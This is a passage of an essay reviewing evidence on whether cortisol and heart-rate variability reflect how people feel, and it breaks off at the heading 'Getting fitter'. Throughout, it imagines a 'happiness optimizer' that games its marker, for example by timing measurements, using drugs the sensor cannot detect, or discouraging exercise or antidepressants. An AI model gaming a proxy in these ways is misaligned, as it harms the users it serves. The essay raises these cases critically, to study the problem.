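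If one study shows that an action moves the marker and another shows that people with better readings feel better, the two are easily mistaken for indirect evidence that the action makes people feel better. Neither study observed what the action does to experience. Before CAST, the case for encainide and flecainide had the same form: the drugs suppressed premature beats, and patients with fewer premature beats lived longer.

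## Cortisol

Researchers have changed volunteers' cortisol with drugs, put them through something unpleasant and asked how they felt, which is the kind of test a target needs. These trials are small, but they measured both cortisol and feelings in the same people. Interpreting them requires some knowledge of where cortisol comes from and what a cortisol reading covers.

### From the brain to the saliva tube

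In response to a threat, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing hormone. This makes the pituitary gland release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood. ACTH then makes the outer layer of the adrenal glands, which sit on top of the kidneys, release cortisol. Cortisol helps the body mobilize energy. It also makes the hypothalamus and pituitary release less of their hormones, so the chain normally limits itself. The sympathetic nervous system responds to the same threat faster, speeding up the heart within seconds. Researchers track this faster response by measuring heart rate or alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva.

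*The Combined Dexamethasone/TSST Paradigm* (Andrews, D'Aguiar and Pruessner, 2012) gives the usual timing for a standard laboratory stress test. Cortisol peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the test begins and returns to its starting level within about an hour. A reading therefore mostly reflects what was happening about half an hour earlier. Suppose someone has an angry phone call, and an app then plays them soothing music. Their cortisol peaks during the music, and a learning system that attributes each change to its latest action will learn to avoid the music.

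Cortisol also has a strong daily rhythm. It rises sharply after waking, then declines until it reaches a low point at night. A system could lower the average cortisol reading simply by moving measurements from breakfast to bedtime.

Cortisol measurements also depend on the type of sample. Carrier proteins hold most of the cortisol in blood, and an ordinary blood test measures both this bound cortisol and the free cortisol that can act on tissues. Saliva contains mainly free cortisol. *Stress and stressors of medical student near-peer tutors during courses* describes salivary cortisol as closely correlated with blood levels, especially with the free fraction, which can enter the brain. However, contraceptive pills that contain estrogen increase the carrier protein, so a woman's total blood cortisol can rise with little change in the free hormone.

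Hair grows about a centimeter a month and takes up cortisol as it grows, so the three centimeters nearest the scalp give a rough average of cortisol over the past three months. This makes hair better suited to a cumulative measure than a single saliva sample. But hair cannot show which days were good, and three months of hard training may produce cortisol levels similar to those from three months of worry.

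Cortisol measurements are noisy even when they draw on many saliva samples from one person. In *Reliability of diurnal salivary cortisol metrics*, Norton, Baranger and colleagues (2023) investigated whether poor reliability could help explain why studies linking daily cortisol to stress and health disagree so often.

### How closely cortisol follows feeling

Andrews and Pruessner (2013), in *The Combined Propranolol/TSST Paradigm*, cite a review of laboratory stress research in which only 27% of 30 studies found an association between cortisol and the emotional experience of stress. For heart and blood pressure measures, 25% of 12 studies found one.

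Counting studies this way is crude because a small study can easily miss a weak link. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 50 people would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time. The review's count is therefore consistent with a real but weak link, and much less consistent with one strong enough for a system to infer how one person feels.

Results from daily life are similar. *Physiological reactions to acute stressors and subjective stress during daily life* reviewed 104 studies that questioned people repeatedly during their daily lives. Just over a third of the studies that compared salivary cortisol with stress at the same time found that the two rose together. The reviewers suggest that cortisol responses may be harder to detect in daily life than in a laboratory, where everyone faces the same stressor.

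Cortisol was higher when people felt negative emotions and lower when they felt positive ones, as expected, in a meta-analysis of daily-life studies by Nataria Joseph, Yanping Jiang and Samuele Zilioli, described in Seaver College's *Nataria Joseph Explores Relationship Between Emotions and Cortisol in Latest Publication*. Earlier findings on positive affect were inconsistent and came mostly from young and middle-aged people, so *Positive and negative affect are associated with salivary cortisol* combined four studies of 476 people aged 56 to 88, who reported their feelings and gave saliva five to seven times a day for a week.

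These associations are small where researchers have measured their size. Psychological and social factors explain roughly 1% to 3.6% of the variation in cortisol around waking, equivalent to correlations of 0.10 to 0.19. The worked example in the previous section used a correlation of 0.3. At 0.15, people with the most favorable 1% of readings would average only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in wellbeing, even if nobody tried to influence the readings.

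The sign of the link can also reverse. *Stress-Induced Cortisol Level Elevations Are Associated With Reduced Negative Affect After Stress* (Het, Schoofs and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed five experiments with 232 participants and found that people whose cortisol rose more had less negative affect after the stress. *Inverse association between stress induced cortisol elevations and negative emotional reactivity* (2023) preregistered the same prediction and tested it on 68 adults. The correlation between the rise in cortisol and the rise in negative affect was −0.24. It was barely significant (p = 0.049), and was no longer significant once the researchers included cortisol from ten minutes later. Cortisol had no relation to changes in positive affect.

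Stressful events raise both cortisol and bad feeling, so the two tend to coincide over a day, even though among people who face the same event, those who release more cortisol may feel somewhat better afterwards. Similarly, bigger fires draw more firefighters and do more damage, but sending fewer firefighters to a given fire would not reduce the damage.

The timing of the reports may also matter. *Inverse association* cites an earlier experiment in which larger cortisol responses went with more stress reported during the test, but not with stress reported after it. A system trained on reports made during a test could learn the opposite rule to one trained on reports made afterward.

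### Why lower is not better

Doctors have long known that people can have too little cortisol, so a cortisol minimizer is wrong to treat every reduction as an improvement. Het and Wolf (2007), in *Mood Changes in Response to Psychosocial Stress in Healthy Young Women*, trace the link between low cortisol and low mood to Thomas Addison, who in 1855 described depressive symptoms in patients with adrenal insufficiency, a condition in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol. Replacing the missing cortisol clears such symptoms. Patients with Cushing's syndrome, who have too much cortisol, sometimes because of a tumor, can be depressed or euphoric, as can people on long courses of steroid drugs. Het and Wolf conclude that cortisol and mood have no simple linear relationship, and warn that clinical observations like these cannot establish cause.

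A fall in cortisol can feel bad even when it is part of a cure. When a surgeon removes a tumor that caused Cushing's syndrome, cortisol may drop from far too high to too low, because the healthy part of the hormonal system has been inactive and can take many months to recover. Patients often go through withdrawal, with exhaustion, aching muscles and low mood. A system measuring only their cortisol would score the first weeks after surgery as a large improvement.

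Long-term opioid use can also suppress the hormonal chain that triggers cortisol release, and some patients develop adrenal insufficiency, with fatigue and weakness. Low cortisol is only one possible cause of these symptoms, since the patients also live with pain and the drug's other effects. Still, their low readings are not evidence that they feel well.

*Long-term psychobiological stress responses following soft political repression*, a study of people persecuted in East Germany, notes that lasting, uncontrollable stress such as bullying or discrimination can disturb the stress system and leave cortisol unusually low. A low cortisol reading can therefore result from either a calm month or years of mistreatment.

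The shape of the daily cortisol curve matters as well as its height. Across 80 studies, a flatter decline over the day was associated with poorer health, though the average correlation was only about 0.15. A healthy person's cortisol is high in the morning, much lower at night, and rises temporarily in response to demands. Flattening that curve at a low level would remove the rises a person needs.

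Builders could instead reward readings that stay within a normal range. This would prevent the crudest failure, but the system would gain no further reward by helping the many unhappy people whose cortisol is already normal. Nandam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Cortisol and Major Depressive Disorder*, found higher cortisol mainly in acute and severe depression. People with atypical depression, a milder form, had responses close to those of healthy volunteers.

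### Switching off the stress response

The suppression experiments all used the Trier Social Stress Test, which is designed to be unpleasant. Participants have ten minutes to prepare for a mock job interview and then speak for five minutes to a panel trained to show almost no reaction. They then do five minutes of mental arithmetic aloud. In one version, they count down from a four-digit number in steps of thirteen and start again after every mistake.

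In the 2012 experiment, Andrews and colleagues randomly assigned 30 healthy young men to take 2 mg of dexamethasone or a placebo the night before the test. Dexamethasone stops the pituitary from releasing ACTH, the hormone that signals the adrenal glands to make cortisol. The treated men's cortisol stayed at or below the lowest level the laboratory could detect, even after the test, but they still felt stressed. Their hearts also beat about ten beats a minute faster than those of the placebo group before, during and after the test.

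Stress ratings did not differ overall between the groups, and after a standard statistical correction the difference in how they changed over time was only a trend (p = 0.077), although the abstract describes ratings as higher after dexamethasone. The experiment gives no sign that suppressing cortisol lowered stress ratings, and only a hint that it raised them.

Dexamethasone complicates this result because it is a glucocorticoid, like cortisol. It acts on many of the same receptors, but a cortisol test doesn't detect it. According to Andrews and colleagues, the doses researchers use strongly activate receptors in the body, but little of the drug reaches the brain. The treated men's cortisol readings were near zero while much of their body was responding as if cortisol were very high, and their brains were getting almost no glucocorticoid of either kind. The experiment therefore did not show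 how people feel when cortisol's effects are reduced throughout the body. A happiness optimizer rewarded for low cortisol readings could choose a drug that replaces cortisol with something stronger that the sensor cannot detect.

A year later Andrews and Pruessner blocked the other stress system. In a double-blind trial, they gave 15 men 80 mg of propranolol, a beta-blocker, an hour before the test, and gave 15 others a placebo. Propranolol slowed the heart and kept alpha-amylase down, but cortisol rose more than it did in the placebo group. The researchers had expected the treated men to find the task less stressful, but the two groups' stress ratings did not differ significantly. An optimizer would therefore have counted the drug as a success if it was rewarded for a slow heart, and as a failure if it was rewarded for low cortisol.

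The two experiments may have used the same placebo group, since both papers report 15 men in that group, with the same average age (23.80 years) and the same spread of ages. If so, an unusually calm or nervous group would have affected both results.

Since suppressing one system seemed to boost the other, Ali, Nitschke and Cooperman (2017) suppressed both in *Suppressing the endocrine and autonomic stress systems*. They gave 22 healthy men and women dexamethasone the day before the test and propranolol an hour before it. Another 24 people took a placebo both times. The drugs stopped cortisol, alpha-amylase and heart rate from rising in response to the test. But after it, the treated group's reported stress still rose, and their mood and self-esteem fell, by about as much as in the placebo group.

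This is the clearest direct evidence that cortisol can stay flat while a person feels stressed. In the treated group, feelings of stress rose without the usual rise in these bodily measures. It is less certain that the drugs gave no relief at all. A trial with groups of 22 and 24 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.83 standard deviations, or about 1.0 with 15 in each group, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

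The drugs also did not block every bodily response to stress. Breathing, muscles and other organs may have kept responding. Dexamethasone acted in cortisol's place, and propranolol also acts directly in the brain. The trial is a good test of cortisol and heart rate as targets, but it does not settle whether people can feel stressed without any bodily involvement.

#### The follow-up in men and women

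The same group then tested the effect of suppressing only one system. In *Systematic manipulations of the biological stress systems*, Ali, Nitschke and colleagues (2020) again compared the drugs with a placebo in a double-blind study. In men, suppressing one system made the other respond more strongly to the test, and their mood did not become significantly worse than usual. In women, the remaining system was more active before the test but responded less to it, and their mood worsened more under stress, whichever system the drug had suppressed.

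In women, then, the marker improved while the experience got worse. An optimizer tuned on the earlier all-male trials would have had no data showing this. The finding is hard to reconcile with the 2017 trial, in which suppressing both systems at once did not visibly worsen mood in a mixed group. Suppressing one system may be more disruptive than suppressing both, or the 2017 trial may have had too few women to show the effect.

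The follow-up is also not an independent check. *The effects of suppressing the biological stress systems on social threat-assessment* (Ali, Cooperman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trials belong to one project, which tested 161 people in two waves. Jens Pruessner is an author of all of them, including the two earlier trials in men. In the threat study, participants rated how threatening faces looked on a ten-point scale, once on an ordinary day and once straight after the stress test. Ratings of angry faces fell by 0.21 points with placebo and rose by 0.09 points in people who had taken both drugs. The difference is small, but it does not suggest that suppressing the stress systems made people feel safer.

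Other researchers' results with propranolol alone are less consistent. In the introduction to a trial in 90 young adults, MacCormack (2021) described earlier findings on whether beta-blockers reduce the feeling of stress as "surprisingly mixed", with many studies reporting no effect.

### Raising cortisol before stress

If cortisol made people feel stressed, taking extra cortisol before the Trier test should make the test feel worse. Het and Wolf gave 44 healthy women either 30 mg of cortisol or a placebo 45 minutes before the test. All were taking contraceptive pills, which reduce the body's own free cortisol response. Just before the test, the treated women had about 45 times as much cortisol in their saliva as the placebo group. The women could not tell which they had taken, and only 4 of the 22 in each group guessed cortisol.

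The two groups were in similar moods before the test. One minute after it, the women who had taken cortisol were in a better mood than those on placebo, by 0.68 standard deviations. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 1.29, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing. The two groups' ratings of calmness and wakefulness did not differ significantly. The experimenters asked about mood five times, and across all five ratings, the difference in how the groups' moods changed was only a trend that did not reach significance.

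Het and Wolf describe two other experiments with similar results. In one, people with social phobia who took cortisone before the Trier test reported less anxiety than those who did not. In the other, healthy volunteers who took cortisol before a distressing film reported less anger and more joy afterwards than volunteers on placebo. One proposed explanation is that cortisol makes it harder to retrieve emotional memories, so a phobic person standing in front of the panel recalls fewer past humiliations.

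The stress experiments with drugs can be set side by side. All comparisons in the table are with placebo.

| Drug before the test | People treated and untreated | Cortisol | Other bodily response | Reported feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 15 and 15 men | Near zero | Heart about 10 beats a minute faster | No significant difference, with a trend toward more stress |
| Propranolol | 15 and 15 men | Larger rise | Slower heart, less alpha-amylase | No significant difference |
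| Both drugs | 22 and 24 men and women | No rise | No rise in heart rate or alpha-amylase | Similar increase in stress |
| Cortisol | 22 and 22 women | About 45 times as high | Similar alpha-amylase | Better mood just after the test |

Lower cortisol did not go with significantly better mood in any of these four trials, and in the only one where mood differed significantly, the group with more cortisol felt better. Rewarding a system for raising cortisol would also be a mistake, because a dose that helps someone through a brief stressful episode may harm them if they take it for days. Het and Wolf list several studies in which people's mood worsened when they took glucocorticoids for days instead of once.

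### Cortisol during the treatment of depression

Some longer-term evidence from patients being treated for depression supports using cortisol as a marker. Nandam and colleagues describe many studies in which months of antidepressant treatment brought cortisol back toward normal. In one, patients who improved on fluoxetine over four months also had less cortisol in their urine.

The relationship between cortisol and recovery is not consistent across treatments. In a trial of 94 patients, amitriptyline and paroxetine worked about equally well, but salivary cortisol fell only in those who got better on amitriptyline. In another study, cortisol in 12 patients who responded to mirtazapine fell for five weeks, then rose above its starting level. Nandam and colleagues found no convincing relationship between cortisol level and response to treatment.

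A system that judged treatments by their initial effect on cortisol would reject some useful ones. Single doses of several common antidepressants raise cortisol in healthy volunteers. Cortisol is also higher half an hour after a session of electroconvulsive therapy, which is especially effective for some severe depressions. In other studies of this therapy, cortisol returned to normal as the depression lifted.

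Mifepristone shows the opposite problem to dexamethasone. It blocks one of cortisol's receptors, which reduces part of the hormone's effect, yet cortisol levels appear to rise in people who take it. Mifepristone has failed three late-stage trials as a treatment for depression.

#### The metyrapone trial

Metyrapone, which blocks cortisol production in the adrenal glands, is the drug closest to what a cortisol minimizer would choose. In an early German trial, 63 hospital patients took either metyrapone or a placebo alongside their antidepressants for three weeks. Two weeks after the metyrapone or placebo was stopped, significantly more patients in the metyrapone group had responded to treatment.

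*Study protocol for the randomised controlled trial* (McAllister-Williams, Smith and colleagues, 2013) describes a larger British trial, the ADD study. Patients who had not recovered after at least two courses of antidepressants took metyrapone or a placebo twice a day for three weeks alongside their usual medication. Researchers compared the two groups' depression scores two weeks after the last capsule.

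The completed trial found no effect on depressive symptoms or cortisol levels. Because cortisol did not change, the trial does not count as a marker-only change, and it cannot show whether lowering cortisol would have helped. The body's own regulation may be part of the reason cortisol did not fall, since a shortage of cortisol prompts the pituitary to release more ACTH, which pushes production back up.

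Nandam and colleagues accept that metyrapone improved mood in some trials, but report that the benefit did not appear to depend on cortisol levels. If that is right, the drug improved mood in some other way, and cortisol would be the wrong target for a system that adjusts the dose.

### Enjoyable things that raise cortisol

Cortisol prepares the body for effort, including effort that people enjoy. Hard exercise raises it, and a competitive match, a stage performance or a parachute jump can too. *Inverse association* uses the term "eustress" (beneficial stress) for activities such as exercise, and suggests that brief rises in cortisol may sometimes be part of how these activities improve mood.

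A cortisol minimizer would steer people away from activities that raise cortisol, such as running, and toward comedy, since cortisol fell in an experiment where people watched a film that made them laugh. Someone who gives up their running club for comedy may lose friends, fitness and the part of the week they liked best. The evidence for this concern is only indirect.

Hibbard's remedy of a longer horizon would help somewhat. Moyers and Hagger (2023), in *Physical activity and cortisol regulation*, note that active people tend to cope with stress better and have smaller bodily reactions to it. A system that looked months ahead might therefore accept the cortisol spike from a run on Tuesday evening in return for smaller spikes later. But it would accept the run only to lower future readings, and would drop it as soon as a pill lowered them further.

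### From one afternoon to months of treatment

The laboratory trials directly support the narrow conclusion that, over an hour or two, healthy young adults can feel thoroughly stressed without any measurable rise in cortisol. There is also direct evidence that suppressing cortisol makes women feel worse, but it comes from a single project and needs to be replicated elsewhere. The direct evidence that extra cortisol softens a bad experience also needs replication, because it comes from a few small experiments, and the benefit may last only minutes.

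These trials don't show whether months of cortisol suppression would leave a person's mood about the same. A single tablet wears off before the body can adapt, and volunteers screened for good health poorly represent people with depression. Cortisol's own effects also seem to reverse within days, from briefly protecting against stress to lowering mood, so there is little reason to expect a result from one afternoon to hold for months.

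For longer periods, the best evidence is clinical, though it is indirect and confounded by illness. It suggests that keeping cortisol well below normal for months would make people feel worse. Doing so would also be physically dangerous, because severe adrenal insufficiency can kill. Patients with Cushing's syndrome do need their cortisol lowered, but their doctors aim for a normal level, give replacement hormone when it falls too far, and ask the patients how they are.

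## Heart-rate variability

Cortisol takes 20 minutes or more to peak, whereas the heart reacts within a beat or two. Cortisol samples also have to be collected and sent to a laboratory, while a watch can record heartbeats day and night with no effort from the wearer. About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, and many of these devices already turn heartbeats into a stress score. A company could already use them to give a happiness optimizer a bodily target.

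### Why the gaps between heartbeats vary

Even at rest, the time between heartbeats varies. The sinus node, a small patch of heart tissue, sets the pace, and two sets of nerves adjust it. The vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the heart and other organs, slows the heart and can act from one beat to the next. The sympathetic nerves speed it up, but their effect builds more slowly and lasts longer. Most of the difference between one interval and the next therefore comes from the vagus. The heart also usually speeds up as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out.

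Under stress, the vagus nerve becomes less active, the heart speeds up and the intervals between beats become more even. This is why researchers treat heart-rate variability as an affect marker. But vagal activity also falls when someone stands up, climbs stairs or digests a large meal.

The most common index for short recordings is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Take four gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 860 milliseconds (ms). The differences between neighbors are 50, −60 and 70. Squaring them removes the minus sign, and the square root of their average gives the index:

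RMSSD = √((50² + 60² + 70²) / 3) = √(11,000 / 3) ≈ 61 ms

Two other indices use the same gaps. SDNN is the standard deviation of the gaps, and pNN50 is the percentage of differences between successive gaps that are larger than 50 ms. Sorting the four gaps in ascending order shows how the three indices differ.

| Gaps (ms) | RMSSD | SDNN | pNN50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800, 850, 790, 860 | 61 ms | 35 ms | 67% |
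| 790, 800, 850, 860 | 30 ms | 35 ms | 0% |

SDNN doesn't depend on the order of the beats, so it also picks up slow drifts over a day. RMSSD measures quick changes between beats, so it mainly reflects vagus nerve activity.

Other indices sort the variation by frequency. High-frequency power covers rhythms of 0.15 to 0.40 cycles per second (9 to 24 breaths a minute), and low-frequency power covers 0.04 to 0.15. When someone slows their breathing to six breaths a minute, its rhythm moves from the high-frequency band to the low-frequency band, so high-frequency power can fall while the swings in heart rate grow. Many studies also report the ratio of low- to high-frequency power, which researchers once took as a measure of the balance between stress and rest. Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* that the evidence does not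 support that interpretation, since the vagus contributes to both bands.

Whether an action counts as a success can depend on the index used. Bylsma, DeMarree and colleagues (2024), in *Resting vagally-mediated heart rate variability in the laboratory*, recorded people while they watched a travel video and again while they followed a breathing guide at 12 breaths a minute. Average RMSSD was almost the same during the video (29.3 ms) and the paced breathing (29.4 ms), but high-frequency power was about 50% higher during the breathing, a rise of 0.43 on a logarithmic scale. A few minutes of paced breathing would therefore have registered as a large improvement for a system rewarded for high-frequency power, but not for one rewarded for RMSSD.

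Low heart-rate variability is a well-established sign of heart disease. Ghazzal and colleagues describe a study of 808 heart attack survivors in which those with a 24-hour SDNN below 50 ms were 5.3 times as likely to die as those above 100 ms. Variability also falls steeply with age. Among 260 healthy people, RMSSD for those in their fifties was about 47% of the level in teenagers. A system that compared people with one another would mostly measure their age, so designers usually compare each wearer with their own past readings.

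### Resting variability and how people feel

Several psychologists have proposed that high resting variability is a sign, or even a cause, of a cheerful temperament. Most of the supporting studies tested about a hundred people or fewer, often undergraduates. *Vagally-Mediated Heart Rate Variability and Indices of Well-Being* (Sloan, Schwarz et al., 2017) tested the idea using 11-minute heart recordings of 967 middle-aged and older Americans, taken while they sat quietly after a caffeine-free breakfast.

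Resting variability had no significant relation to positive affect or to any of the study's measures of wellbeing, such as purpose in life and self-acceptance. Higher variability was associated with less negative affect, but only after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, weight, smoking and similar factors. That adjustment is defensible because older people have lower variability and tend to report fewer bad moods, so age could hide a real link. But the adjusted result compares different people of similar age and health, so it doesn't show what happens when one person's variability changes.

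Participants completed the mood and wellbeing surveys an average of 846 days before their heart recordings, which is an obvious weakness. Sloan and colleagues tested whether longer delays were associated with a weaker link and found no convincing evidence that they were. Participants also answered questions about happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression at the recording visit, and none of those answers correlated with heart-rate variability either.

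Bylsma and colleagues left almost no delay between the laboratory visit and the surveys. Their 303 adults answered six short surveys a day for a week, starting within four days of the visit. Resting variability had correlations of 0.05 to 0.07 with positive affect, 0.04 to 0.06 with wellbeing and −0.06 to −0.09 with negative affect, none of them statistically significant. With a sample of this size, a true correlation much above 0.18 with positive affect is unlikely. If the correlation were 0.07, people with the highest 1% of variability readings would average only 0.19 standard deviations above the mean in positive affect. The participants varied enough in contentment for a link to show, since 42% met the criteria for an emotional disorder such as social anxiety or depression.

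The one robust finding in that study was that people with higher heart-rate variability spent less time ruminating on bad feelings or distracting themselves from them. Variability may reflect how people manage emotions but reveal little about how pleasant their days are.

*Cardiac vagal tone is associated with physical activity* followed 2,252 people in Belgium for ten years. Those who were more active at the start had higher resting heart-rate variability at the end. Depressive symptoms, work stress and social support showed no such relation.

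#### The evidence on the other side

Acute stress lowers heart-rate variability enough for laboratories to detect the effect routinely. Ghazzal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies that supports variability as a measure of stress. They also cite pooled analyses in which people with major depression or anxiety disorders had lower RMSSD and high-frequency power than healthy people, and a study of nearly 10,000 adults in which low daytime RMSSD was associated with more depressive symptoms. In *Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables*, Hernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed five studies and reported a correlation of −0.22 between resting variability and depressive symptoms.

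These results can all be right. A correlation of −0.22 leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained, and patients can differ from healthy volunteers on average even when the two groups overlap heavily. Depressed people also tend to sleep badly and exercise less, both of which lower variability regardless of mood. Medication may matter too. In Bylsma and colleagues' sample, people taking a common class of antidepressants had slightly lower variability, although the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for age and other factors. A system rewarded for raising variability might learn to discourage people from taking those drugs.

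A strong stressor reliably lowers heart-rate variability, but most low readings have some other cause, the same problem as with the smiling shop staff. When Karmakar, Khandoker and colleagues tilted five volunteers from lying flat to nearly upright, the average of their short-term index fell from 28.7 to 12.0 ms, though nobody had upset them.

Hernandez and colleagues found little evidence of a link within individuals. Across their studies, a person's stress and mood on one day were not significantly related to their resting variability that night or the next morning. The exception was a study of 25 Dutch student interns, who had higher variability after days with more time to recover from work, less mental exhaustion and less alcohol. Some research with continuous recording has found more support for a link. Bylsma and colleagues mention a study in which moments of higher variability went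 with more positive and less negative affect.

### Stress scores on watches

Most wearers see a stress score between 0 and 100 instead of their RMSSD. A company calculates the score from their heart rate, its variability and their movement, with a private formula. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji et al., 2025) is the largest test so far of whether that score follows felt stress. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and answered four surveys a day on their phones. The surveys included the item "I feel stressed right now," rated from 1 to 7. The main analysis of stress included 730 students and compared each answer with the watch's average score in the surrounding half hour.

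When a student's answer about stress rose by one point, their watch score rose by 0.49 points. A student going from no stress to the maximum would thus gain about 3 points out of 100, although a typical student's score varied by about 22 points for other reasons. The standardized association was 0.026. Noise in the answers cannot explain a figure this low, because even if half their variation had been random error, correcting for it would raise the figure only to about 0.037.

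The direction of the link also varied between students. If students' individual slopes follow a bell curve, about 35% had a negative slope, meaning their watch scores were lower when they felt more stressed. Time of day predicted the score far better than stress did. Siepe and colleagues repeated the analysis with windows from 15 minutes to 4 hours, placed before, around or after each survey, and the result barely changed.

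The study excluded students with moderate or severe depression at enrollment, and the rest were mostly calm, with an average answer of 2.4, so the score might do better among people under heavy strain. It may also be that the watch measures the body well, but the body reacts in much the same way to different kinds of excitement. Eiko Fried, who led the wider project, told Leiden University that a heartbeat can change because someone is "afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused."

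A laboratory experiment supports this second explanation. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) had 60 people do restful and stressful tasks while wearing a Garmin watch and a chest strap. The watch's stress score clearly differed between stressful tasks and rest, but it only marginally predicted how stressed people said they felt. Plain heart rate was a better predictor.

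#### Energized days and evenings with a drink

Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues, all PepsiCo employees, followed 39 people who wore a Whoop wristband for three months (*Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, 2026). The researchers compared overnight RMSSD with daily yes-or-no answers about how participants felt and what they had drunk.

| Daily answer | RMSSD if yes | RMSSD if no |
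|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 63.5 ms | 63.1 ms |
| Nervous or anxious | 62.9 ms | 63.7 ms |
| Emotionally and mentally stable | 64.0 ms | 60.7 ms |
| Energized | 64.1 ms | 66.9 ms |
| Motivated | 63.1 ms | 65.3 ms |
| Drank alcohol | 54.5 ms | 66.2 ms |

The differences for stress and nervousness were not significant. Feeling stable went with higher variability, as the theory predicts, but feeling energized or motivated went with lower variability. Both are pleasant, high-arousal states, and a system that maximized RMSSD would have a small incentive to prevent them. It would have a much larger incentive to stop people drinking. That would probably benefit many of them, but the system would not distinguish a glass of wine at a friend's birthday from a bottle drunk alone at home.

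These figures need some caution because the analysis treated each day as an independent observation, even though all the days came from the same 39 people. If the heavier drinkers were also less fit, part of the alcohol gap would reflect their fitness. The same flaw could hide a link between stress and variability within individuals.

Hannon, O'Hagan and colleagues (2025) got a better result from more careful measurement in *Associations Between Daily Heart Rate Variability and Self-Reported Wellness*. Forty-one adults lay still for five minutes after waking, wearing a chest strap, and then rated their stress, fatigue, sleep and soreness before seeing any feedback. Over 424 mornings, higher RMSSD was associated with less stress, less fatigue and, most strongly, better sleep. The effects were modest, and the model did not fully separate day-to-day changes within a person from differences between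 people.

Movement, posture and weaker sensors may explain some of the disappointing results from watches. But Sloan and colleagues also recorded people at rest with good equipment and found almost no link between heart-rate variability and positive feeling. The favorable result may also reflect a shared cause, since poor sleep could lower both a person's mood and their morning heart-rate variability.

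### Slow breathing

The simplest way to raise heart-rate variability is to breathe about six times a minute, which takes about a minute to learn. At that rate, breathing lines up with a slower rhythm in the body's control of blood pressure, and the swings in heart rate become especially large. In biofeedback training, people already use heart-rate variability as an optimization target by watching a display of their heart rate and adjusting their breathing until the swings are as wide as possible.

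Many people who train with heart-rate-variability biofeedback report feeling better. A 2017 meta-analysis by Goessl, Curtiss and Hofmann pooled 24 studies and found that self-reported stress and anxiety fell by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. A more recent meta-analysis of breathing exercises in general, by Fincham and colleagues, found a smaller benefit for stress of 0.35 standard deviations, and most of its trials had a moderate risk of bias. Trainees in such studies know they are being treated, expect to feel calmer and spend time sitting quietly, and any of this could help without a change in the heart.

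Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh (2023), in *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing*, designed a trial to isolate the effect of breathing rate. They recruited 400 adults in the United Kingdom through an online research platform and randomly assigned them to breathe at about 5.5 or at 12 breaths a minute, for about ten minutes a day over four weeks. Twelve is the low end of the normal resting range. The same instructor recorded both audio guides with the same background sound, and the researchers called both exercises "rhythmic breathing." After the first session, the two groups found their exercise equally credible and expected equal benefit from it.

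Participants rated their stress, anxiety and depression on scales from 0 to 42, where lower is better.

| Measure and breathing rate | Before | After four weeks | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, 5.5 a minute | 15.7 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| Stress, 12 a minute | 15.6 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Anxiety, 5.5 a minute | 8.9 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Anxiety, 12 a minute | 8.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Depression, 5.5 a minute | 12.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
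| Depression, 12 a minute | 12.3 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

Both groups improved by 3.0 points on stress over the four weeks, and slow breathing gave no measurable advantage on any of these scales. Self-rated wellbeing, measured on a separate questionnaire, also improved in both groups, with no difference between them.

This null result is more informative than most. About 190 people in each group completed the survey at four weeks. A rough 95% interval for the difference in stress between the groups runs from about 1.5 points in favor of slow breathing to 1.7 points against it. Fincham and colleagues had planned for a benefit of 0.35 standard deviations, or about 2.7 points, which is well outside that range. A benefit of about one point remains possible.

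The trial had no untreated group, so it does not show that breathing exercises are useless. Ten quiet minutes a day may have helped everyone. People may also have signed up during a bad period that would have passed anyway.

The trial's main limitation as evidence about the marker is that it did not record participants' heart activity. Other research shows that breathing at this rate enlarges the swings in heart rate, and this trial shows that it relieves stress no more than breathing at 12 breaths a minute. Together, these findings suggest that it changes the marker without further reducing stress, but the evidence is indirect. Participants reported their own practice, so some may have skipped sessions or drifted back to their usual pace. Breathing at 12 breaths a minute looks like a fair comparison for studying RMSSD, which it did not change in Bylsma and colleagues' laboratory study. It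 is less suitable for studying high-frequency power, which it raised.

#### Trials that measured the heart and the feeling

Ráčková, Diamond and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The effects of coherent breathing and blue light after an acute stress*. They stressed 29 people in a workplace laboratory with cold water and mental arithmetic while observers judged them. For the next 15 minutes, participants either breathed at 5.5 breaths a minute, guided by sounds and pulses of blue light, or lay on a bed in complete darkness. Each participant completed the two conditions three weeks apart.

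Participants' stress ratings were about 24% lower after the guided breathing than after the dark room. Positive affect was 1.85 points higher after the breathing session on a scale from 10 to 50, and participants felt less sleepy. Negative affect, RMSSD and low-frequency power did not differ.

Experience improved here while the marker did not change, which is the reverse of a marker-only change. A system rewarded for variability would have dropped the session as useless. But the trial does not show what helped. Blue light can make people more alert, and lying in the dark after a stressful test may leave them to brood. The researchers describe the design as double-blind, though participants could easily tell flashing blue light from darkness. Several of the researchers and some of the participants worked for the company that developed the device.

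Breathing at this pace did not change variability, which is puzzling. Some participants may have ignored the guide, or the sample may have been too small to detect a change. Ráčková and colleagues mention another recent experiment in a simulated office, in which light-guided breathing did speed the recovery of RMSSD after stress.

Ungaro and colleagues report a similar mismatch in a yoga trial. Thirteen undergraduates did yoga the day before one test and studied quietly the day before another. They reported less stress after yoga, but their variability did not reflect it. Both trials are small. They give direct evidence that people can feel better without a detectable rise in variability, but none on whether raising variability makes people feel better.

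### Getting fitter

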